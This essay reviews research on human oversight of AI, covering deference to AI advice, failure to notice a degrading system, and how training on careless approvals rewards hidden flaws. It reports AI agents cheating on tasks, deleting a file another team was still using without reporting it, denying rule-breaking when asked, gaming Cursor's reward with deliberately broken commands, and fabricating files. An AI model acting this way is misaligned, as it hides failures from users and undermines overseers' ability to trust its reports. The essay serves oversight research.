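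If people treated AI as a general authority, they should have deferred to it whether it graded harshly or leniently. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests they didn't because people see strictness, but not leniency, as a sign of competence. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is muddled. The paper reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's in both versions, yet it attributes most of the effect on harsh grades to teachers thinking the AI more able. These can't both be right unless teachers were more willing to overrule graders they rated as more able. Teachers also rated ability only after choosing their grade, and Shaw and Nave's measure of trust has the same weakness.

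The teachers said they didn't much want AI to grade, but some deferred to it anyway. Megalokonomou told Dolan, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." Deference seemed strongest among teachers who were younger, better educated or more confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues warn that these group comparisons are uncertain.

A label seems to matter less when the source gives an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) ran a survey experiment with 1,601 people for *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. The messages argued for or against public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026). Telling people that an AI or a human expert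 had written the message didn't change this effect, even though most of them believed the label.

A grade of 5 out of 10 comes with no reasons, so a teacher has little to go on besides her own reading of the homework and the grader's name, whereas someone reading a policy message can judge its argument. That would explain why the label had an effect in the grading experiment but not in the policy one, although marking homework and forming a political opinion differ in many other ways. Coding agents are more like the policy messages, because they mostly give reasons for what they propose.

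Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so seeing them didn't improve performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as though they were independent of their own information. Both are mistakes in combining evidence, and people deferring to an authority wouldn't give its predictions too little weight.

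The source's status therefore has a small effect in at least one situation. With a harsh grade, the AI label left teachers 0.2 to 0.3 points further from the right answer. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the grade were still 1.38 points away, although they could work out the answer from a checklist. Some of that distance may be ordinary generosity or strictness, which can't be measured separately because every group saw a 5 before grading. Even so, persuading teachers to regard AI as just another colleague would remove only the 0.2 to 0.3 points, and they would still correct little more than half of a 3-point mistake.

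## Whether people notice when a trusted system gets worse

Trust in an AI system would be much less dangerous if people withdrew it when the system got worse. A programmer could check her coding agent's work less while it was doing well, then check more if an update caused it to make more mistakes. The argument for checking reliable AI less depends on people doing something like this, but a reviewer who has stopped checking may never notice the decline.

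### How little a reviewer sees

Suppose 1% of a system's outputs are flawed and a reviewer checks one output in ten, chosen at random. Of every 1,000 outputs, ten are flawed on average, and she checks 100. Even if she catches every flaw in those 100, she finds only one on average.

The table shows what happens if the system gets worse or she checks less.

| Outputs with a flaw | Outputs checked | Flaws seen per 1,000 outputs | Flaws missed per 1,000 outputs |
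|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2% | 1 in 10 | 2 | 18 |
| 2% | 1 in 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 | 99 |

If a system starts producing twice as many flaws while a reviewer's growing trust leads her to check half as often, she sees as many flaws as before.

Chance makes the decline harder to spot. If the flaw rate doubles from 1% to 2% and a reviewer keeps checking one output in ten, she still has a 40% chance of seeing no more than one flaw in the next 1,000 outputs. If the rate stays at 1%, she has a 26% chance of seeing two or more, so she would often be wrong to treat a second flaw as a sign of decline.

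Many failures also stay hidden unless someone looks for them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A user who looked only at the free space would have thought the agent had done well.

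Asking the system about its work may not help either. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every model in one set of hacking tests sometimes tried to break the rules to reach its goal. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, most of the models did not admit this when asked afterwards.

### Doctors with a failing heart-sound system

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether doctors notice a decline in an AI system's advice when they have to examine every case. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's advice. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier testing,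 then made its advice worse after every ten recordings.

| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Above 60% |
| 21–30 | 50% | Above 50% |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58.3% |

From the eleventh recording on, the physicians did better than the AI but worse than physicians without its advice. The comparison comes from the half of the group who answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own. This precaution did not improve accuracy overall.

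Only six of the physicians (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline, but this figure may be too high because the question could have suggested the answer. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the system had gone from almost always right to always wrong.

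All of the AI's advice on the last ten recordings was wrong, so the physicians' 58.3% accuracy means that they rejected more than half of it. Many physicians must have disagreed with the system repeatedly without concluding that it had failed.

Disagreement with the AI was the physicians' main evidence that it had gotten worse, because the procedure did not include telling them the right diagnoses. Suppose a physician is right about 75% of heart sounds on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI about three times in the first ten recordings and seven or eight times in the last ten. She couldn't tell from this large change who was wrong, because she would see the same pattern if the AI were still good and she had suddenly become bad at the task.

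Physicians who answered first became less confident in their initial answers as the trial went on, although these answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues found that this confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI did. They tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the system.

The trial has several weaknesses as a test of ordinary practice. The stages always came in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the loss of confidence. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. They meant this as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it may have confused people. A real system would also rarely fall from 90% to 0% in one sitting. A slower decline would give physicians more cases to learn from, but also a much smaller change to notice.

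*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The study can't show that the good start made things worse, because nobody worked with a system that was wrong from the beginning. Experience did help, probably because experts have better evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's suggestions. But Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, report that physicians too struggle to learn from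 evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

### Being told the right answers

If the physicians' problem was that they couldn't tell who was wrong, telling them the right answers should help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed it to argue for whichever answer they chose, using false information if necessary.

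The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. Some experiments also had an adviser that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

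| Situation | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, told the right answers (experiment 1) | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, not told (experiment 2) | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, told the right answers (experiment 3) | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct, not told (experiment 3) | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answer after each conversation relied much more on the good adviser than on the bad one. People who didn't learn it relied on both about equally (chance could explain the gap between 38% and 48%). The researchers ran the first two experiments at different times, with different students, but in the third they randomly chose who would learn the right answers and found the same pattern.

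The people who weren't told the right answers did notice some of the bad adviser's mistakes. In the first four conversations of experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to the good adviser's answer 83% of the time and to the bad adviser's 53% of the time. By the fifth conversation, the difference was gone. Like the physicians, they rejected individual wrong answers without becoming more sceptical of the system that gave them. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

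Here too, people sometimes relied on a system they didn't trust, even when they knew about its mistakes. In experiment 1, those with the bad adviser rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but they still took its advice 61% of the time in the last conversation, when they had little idea of the answer themselves.

These results are good news for oversight where reviewers find out quickly whether the system was right. But feedback can also make the first failure of a good system more dangerous, because people who have correctly learned to trust the system are easier to mislead when it changes. In experiment 3, the adviser in the fifth conversation was always wrong, and participants started out about 95% confident in the right answer. An adviser with a perfect record talked 67% of them out of that answer when feedback had shown them the record, compared with 38% when they had no feedback.

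This is also some of the best evidence that trust causes deference, because the researchers assigned the adviser's record at random. Although it is sensible to rely more on an adviser with a perfect record, it is a mistake to assume that the record will continue.

One limit of these experiments is that nobody earned money for right answers. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, small payments made people with AI more accurate. The first three experiments used students at one American university, and each person had only five short conversations, which is very different from using the same system for a year. The adviser was also meant to persuade people of its assigned answer, whereas most AI systems that get worse have no such purpose.

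### After a visible failure

Programmers get some feedback automatically, because bad code often fails its tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues examined in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) whether one such failure makes people check later work more carefully. The 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the provided checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch.

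People readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did more than run the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to review its code, but many of these efforts couldn't have revealed the defect. For example, in one task the agent's code for calculating a customer's bill ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

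Participants also had little sense of when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that visible failures make people more careful, but that the effect fades quickly after a success. If so, a system that usually works would regain its users' trust soon after each occasional failure.

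The evidence for this is weak. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Some defects were also much harder to find than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. People fixed 39% of silent defects that came before any visible failure. If a failure only gave them a temporary boost, the rate should have returned to about 39% rather than dropping to 9%, so something else, perhaps chance, must explain part of the fall. When the researchers compared all silent defects before and after a visible failure, they found no difference.

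A different kind of feedback may have had a larger effect. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. People fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing these results and 51% afterwards. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. One participant described expecting to pass all three tasks, failing one, and then suspecting a trap. The improvement fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people adjust when they learn the right answers, but practice could also have produced it. Participants were almost as confident in the second half as in the first.

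The order of a system's successes and failures can affect trust even when its overall accuracy stays the same. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators or social media moderators working with an AI classifier. Each person saw 14 images. For most, the classifier made one mistake, either minor or severe, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. Some people saw no mistakes. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the classifier.

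Freel and colleagues found that people's trust in a classifier that made a single mistake depended on when the mistake came and how severe it was, even though the timing made no difference to the classifier's accuracy. They warn that a designer could raise trust by making sessions end on a success. A system that is getting worse could gain trust in the same way by accident, if its last few outputs happened to be good.

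All the classifier's mistakes in this study were false alarms, in which it flagged a harmless image as dangerous. Users can spot a false alarm by looking at the image, but a missed threat produces no alert to prompt a check. The study therefore shows how people respond to errors they have a good chance of noticing. It also measured people's opinions of the classifier, not how many of its later mistakes they would have caught.

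### When the model changes

A system can also get worse when a different model replaces the old one. A user may switch models to save money, or the company that runs her coding agent may change the model behind it. If she keeps the checking habits she learned with the old model, she is trusting the new one based on the old one's record.

Models differ enough for this to matter. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published figures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. The test used 25 scenarios, so these rates may not match those in everyday work.

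If they did match, a user who inspected 100 of GPT-6.2 Astra's tasks would have a 45% chance of finding no cheating, and she could then reasonably stop inspecting. If she didn't inspect Gemini 3.8 Flash's work either, she would miss about 63 cheats in every 100 tasks.

A change that large is easy to detect for anyone who still checks and can recognise cheating. Smaller changes are harder to detect, and they can occur between models of the same brand. Gray Swan reports cheating rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A user who moved from Neon to Hydrogen and inspected ten tasks would have a 13% chance of seeing no cheating, although the new model cheats more than twice as often. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer either, since AISI found no clear link between capability and how often a model tried to cheat in the hacking tests.

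Whether people carry trust from one model to another is a separate question. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on an unfamiliar AI adviser from the start. In the first conversation of experiment 4, people whose adviser disagreed with them switched to its answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 50% of the time when it was another participant. The researchers conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

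One explanation is that people had learned to trust chatbots elsewhere and treated this one the same way. The researchers hadn't told them that the adviser was an AI, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed it afterwards. However, the third experiment counts against reputation as the main cause. Some people saw only a one-line answer from "The LLM Assistant" and adopted it in the last round 17% of the time, compared with 42% for people who had a conversation. The arguments seem to have mattered more than the knowledge that they came from an AI. If so, a new model can persuade people immediately, without relying on its predecessor's record.

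The same research had to change models when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the fourth experiment, and the researchers replaced it with GPT-5. In 4.6% of the conversations where GPT-4.5 had to defend a false answer, it conceded that the participant was right (counting only questions that the fourth experiment also used). GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations. It also flattered people less, but made misleading statements more often when arguing for a false answer (in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5). A user who had relied on the old model to back down when it was wrong would have lost that warning, and might have seen the new model's steadiness as an improvement.

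## What careless approval does to the training of AI systems

When a reviewer approves a bad output, the harm is usually limited to the people who rely on it. If a developer trains on that approval, the next model becomes more likely to produce similar outputs for everyone who uses it. A model trained on careless approvals could also learn which mistakes reviewers let through.

### How an approval becomes a training signal

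Training on human feedback traditionally has three stages. A developer first trains a model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer raters will prefer. Finally, the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *a* and *b*, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

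1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

If raters prefer a polished wrong answer to an honest "I couldn't do this" in 65% of comparisons, the wrong answer's score ends up about 0.6 higher. The raters' reasons don't enter the calculation, and a choice made in two seconds counts as much as one made in ten minutes.

Some developers also train on what users do. Cursor, a code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. The system handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept or reject (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the idea, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. It uses acceptances and rejections directly as rewards, without a reward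 model.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, this training made the agent's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether a user accepted it, because users can delete a bad edit later. But an edit with a security hole also stays if nobody discovers the hole.

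### When hiding a failure pays

Suppose an agent can't finish a task. It can report the failure honestly, or it can hand in a fluent output with a hidden flaw. The reviewer checks a share *q* of outputs and catches a flaw with chance *d* when she checks. She approves every fluent output that she doesn't check, so the chance that she approves the flawed one is

1 − *q* × *d*

Suppose *d* is 0.7 and she approves 60% of honest reports of failure, because they are useful but not what she asked for.

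| Outputs checked | Flawed output approved | Honest report approved | What earns more approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 60% | Honesty |
| 57% | 60% | 60% | Neither |
| 30% | 79% | 60% | Hiding the flaw |

Training pushes the agent towards whichever behaviour earns more approval. If a reviewer goes from checking 80% of outputs to checking 30%, the agent therefore learns to write dishonest reports instead of honest ones, even though she approves honest reports as often as before.

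Her skill matters as much as her effort. Honesty earns more approval only if *q* × *d* is above 0.4, so if she catches fewer than 40% of the flaws she looks for, even checking every output won't be enough. The loss of skill that Bainbridge feared would lower *d*.

Careless approval is harmful in this model because it consistently favours flawed outputs over honest reports. Suppose the reviewer instead approves half of all unchecked outputs at random, including honest reports. If she checks 30%, she approves 44% of flawed outputs and 53% of honest reports. Honest reports would still be approved more often even if she checked only rarely. Random approval weakens the training signal, but a developer can compensate by collecting more data. More data won't help if reviewers consistently approve fluent outputs without checking them.

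Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about paid raters. They suggest that prolonged stress may change what raters notice and reward, and that if stress biases many raters in the same direction, averaging their ratings won't remove the effect. They propose tests of this hypothesis but report no data. They note that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who compare answers.

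A developer could also change the incentive by penalizing a caught flaw more heavily than an ordinary rejection. If an approval earns 1 point and a rejection earns 0, a penalty of about 0.9 points for each caught flaw would make honesty the higher-scoring strategy even when the reviewer checks only 30% of outputs. This works only for flaws she can catch, because an agent that learns to produce a kind of flaw she never notices is never penalized for it.

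### A feedback loop, and how much of it anyone has seen

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe how careless approval could reinforce itself. A tired reviewer approves plans because they read well. If developers treat her approvals as evidence of success, training favours confident summaries, fewer interruptions and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make it harder for her to think critically, so she approves even more. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they measure approval but want correct work that somebody has examined.

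The paper itself calls the loop "potential", and the evidence for its links varies.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Reviewers check less over time | Partly observed, since approvals rise but the cause is unclear |
| Inattentive reviewers approve flawed outputs | Observed in tests with planted errors |
| Developers train models on users' approvals | Observed |
| Training on approvals makes a model please people at the expense of good answers | Observed in at least one case |
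| Training makes flaws harder for people to notice | Conjecture, with disputed evidence |
| The new outputs make people check even less | Conjecture |

A clear case of training on approval going wrong is the update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

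Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because users in a small trial liked it, then began withdrawing it within days. Users' approval therefore did harm both in training and in the decision to release. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. There is also no sign that the people who clicked thumbs-up were tired or careless, and they may have read the answers closely and liked them.

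Cursor's experience shows how quickly a model can find gaps in a reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking users questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. Both problems came from how Cursor calculated the reward, though, rather than from inattentive users.

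For a while, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to provide direct evidence that training on approval makes flaws harder to notice. In the study, people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems.

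A later re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the experiments' code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When the reviewers corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. That incentive follows from arithmetic like that in the example above, but how strongly it affects real models is still unknown.

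Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also cite research in which agents hid failures from their users, for example by fabricating files or swapping in a different source for one they couldn't reach. So agents do sometimes choose the dishonest option in the example, but the research doesn't show that they learned to do so from careless approvals.

### Harmful conversations that users rated highly

Even attentive users may approve of answers that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. In the study, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions go against those values.

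A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. An AI model rated that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In severe cases, Claude agreed with users who believed the government or their relatives were persecuting them, or wrote all of someone's romantic messages.

Such cases were rare. The most common severe kind, potential to distort a user's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, so the problem is smallest in the work that coding agents do.

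Sharma and colleagues looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

The ratings differed when the harm seemed to have already happened. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still rated those conversations above average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their values, and many of these users said they regretted it. "It wasn't me," some wrote about messages that Claude had drafted for them. People seem to penalise a system only for harm they notice, so training on their approval risks rewarding harm they miss.

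These comparisons don't prove that users preferred the harmful answers. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, nobody saw an alternative answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could explain the rise, but the researchers say that changes in who gave feedback, or in what people were willing to disclose, could also explain it.

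One test in the study counts against a strong version of the loop. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and used a reward model of the kind developers use to pick the best answers. Selecting answers this way made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. Something between users' raw ratings and the reward model seems to have removed most of the bias toward such answers.

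### Why people approve of flattery

Experiments give better evidence that people prefer answers that flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also gave the models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of these cases.

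The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, they randomly assigned 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI system. Those who used the flattering system were afterwards more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In both experiments, people rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering system more and were more willing to use it again.

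Participants were randomly assigned to the systems, so the flattery must have caused the extra trust. This extends the view that trust weakens oversight, in which people come to trust a system because of its good record. Here they trusted it more because it agreed with them, even though its advice was arguably worse. Developers who train on users' ratings may therefore produce systems that people trust more for reasons unrelated to reliability.

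A quarrel with a friend, however, has no correct answer to check against, and people have strong feelings about whether they were right. A programmer reviewing a pull request has less reason to feel flattered. The nearest equivalent in her work may be an agent that praises her plan instead of pointing out its flaw, or one that announces success too readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also cautions that the evidence that training on human preferences increases flattery is mostly observational, and that it is often unclear whether the reward or the training method is responsible.

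### Careful judges who already know the model's answer

Developers could rely on careful, well-paid evaluators instead of ordinary users. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for methods that let weaker judges, such as people, supervise models that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works when judges know which answer the model favours and that the model is right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

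In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after questioning the model, so they would have done slightly better by copying its answers. Showing them the model's arguments for both sides didn't improve overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

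The second study gave judges much better conditions. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task, paid them $17.50 a question, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 answers online. After this research, they were more confident in the model's answers than before, including the wrong ones. This remained true when some of them could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

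Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who found that one of the model's claims was true may have taken this as support for its whole answer. In terms of the earlier example, the participants checked every output, so *q* was 1, but *d* still wasn't high.

Another possible explanation is that the available sources mislead everybody on the questions the model got wrong. To rule this out, researchers would need a comparison group who researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer. The study had only ten such people, and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who saw the model's answer, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Those two scores may mean that the model's answer held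 some people back, but ten people are too few to show it.

The models in both studies date from 2023, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of this kind. That could make the bias worse, since a judge has more reason to expect the model to be right. Recchia and colleagues add that the judge can be biased before seeing the model's answer. Someone testing whether a powerful model is safe can guess that its answer will be yes, and may start out inclined to agree.

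### Moving the job to tests and AI raters

Developers can reply that they now depend less on approvals. According to Sharma and colleagues, training now often includes material that AI models generate from written principles, although human feedback still plays a central part. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, where software can check the results. If most of the reward comes from sources other than approvals, a tired programmer's careless clicks have much less effect on the model.

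Automated tests prevent lapses in attention, because a program checks the last output as thoroughly as the first, but people still have to decide what to test for. Tests that detect only 30% of flaws would approve 70% of flawed outputs, even if they ran on every output. If honest reports of failure were approved 60% of the time, an AI system would still gain approval more often by hiding a flaw than by reporting it.

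Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulations. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a user who wants working code will complain. This is a good argument for failures that users notice, but it doesn't apply to the ones they miss.

AI raters can judge qualities that no test can, such as whether an explanation is clear, but they have blind spots. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers used AI to introduce problems into good answers. Versions produced with user feedback resolved more of the problems, but an AI judge tended to prefer versions produced without it. A developer who replaced users with that judge would have lost useful information.

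The people who decide whether an AI rater is good enough can also defer to it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, and some of these people saw suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people adopted them so often that their labels came to resemble the AI's. The AI scored much higher against these labels than against labels from people who had worked alone. On some labels, the difference was as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

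Suppose an AI rater is wrong 20% of the time, and the employee who audits it sees its verdict before forming her own. If she accepts half of its wrong verdicts, she will report an error rate of 10%. Her managers may then give the rater more work, for the same reason that the manager in the earlier example cut her team of reviewers.

Automated tests therefore remove the problem of careless approval where a test can establish the right answer. Where somebody has to judge, AI raters move the problem to the people who audit the raters. A developer can give a few auditors time, training and the power to object, which it can't do for millions of users. But a programmer who approves one bad output contributes one data point, while an auditor who approves a flawed rater lets it score every output in a training run with the same flaw.

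OpenAI's auditors objected mildly in April 2025, but the company trusted its measurements instead. It has since promised to block releases over such doubts even when its measurements look good.

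## Whether human checking can be repaired or should be moved

An organisation worried about careless approvals can try to make its reviewers better at checking, or it can give the routine checks to software and save people for fewer, larger decisions. Most experiments concern the first option, while AI companies have been moving towards the second.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

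*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) is the best-known test of cognitive forcing. People looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. With the forcing designs, people had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

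| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing also brought no overall gain. We can infer from the figures that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. Forcing may therefore have made people doubt good advice as well as bad.

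People did best when the AI was wrong if they used the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses designs by user satisfaction will tend to drop the most effective ones. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy thinking hard, though this depends on the measure. People who don't enjoy it also got much better at picking the ingredient to remove, but only those who do clearly improved at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

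The 2026 trial with a failing heart-sound system is less encouraging. In the last stage, when all the AI's advice was wrong, physicians who answered before seeing the advice were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Each group had only 24 people, whose scores varied widely, so chance could explain a gap of this size in a single stage. But there was no sign in the trial that answering first helped. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first might still preserve diagnostic skill, though it would take extra time. A one-session trial couldn't test whether it preserves skill.

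Forcing questions can also be about an agent's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the five contained errors. Before judging the work, some people had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

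People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than those who had no questions. In one of the paper's adjusted analyses, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, although those questions worked less well.

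### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning costs almost nothing and doesn't slow anyone down. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings, run at the University of Deusto and online. Participants classified fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60 samples, all with nearly equal numbers of each. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten.

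| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (told that 20% of the advice was wrong) | 13% | 29% | – |
| 2 (told that AI can be biased and make errors) | 17% | 30% | – |
| 3 (same warning as experiment 2) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In the first experiment, another group learned that 80% of the advice was correct, which is the same information worded differently. This group made errors on 20% of the samples, though chance could explain the difference between the two wordings. In the third experiment, which was larger than the first two, the warning barely helped while the AI was on. People who had no AI made almost no errors, so the task was easy.

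Warnings may have a weak effect because people learn from them that the system fails, but not on which cases. The unwarned students in the first experiment estimated afterwards that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they had followed its bad advice. They might have done better with a warning to look closely at samples with nearly equal numbers of cells.

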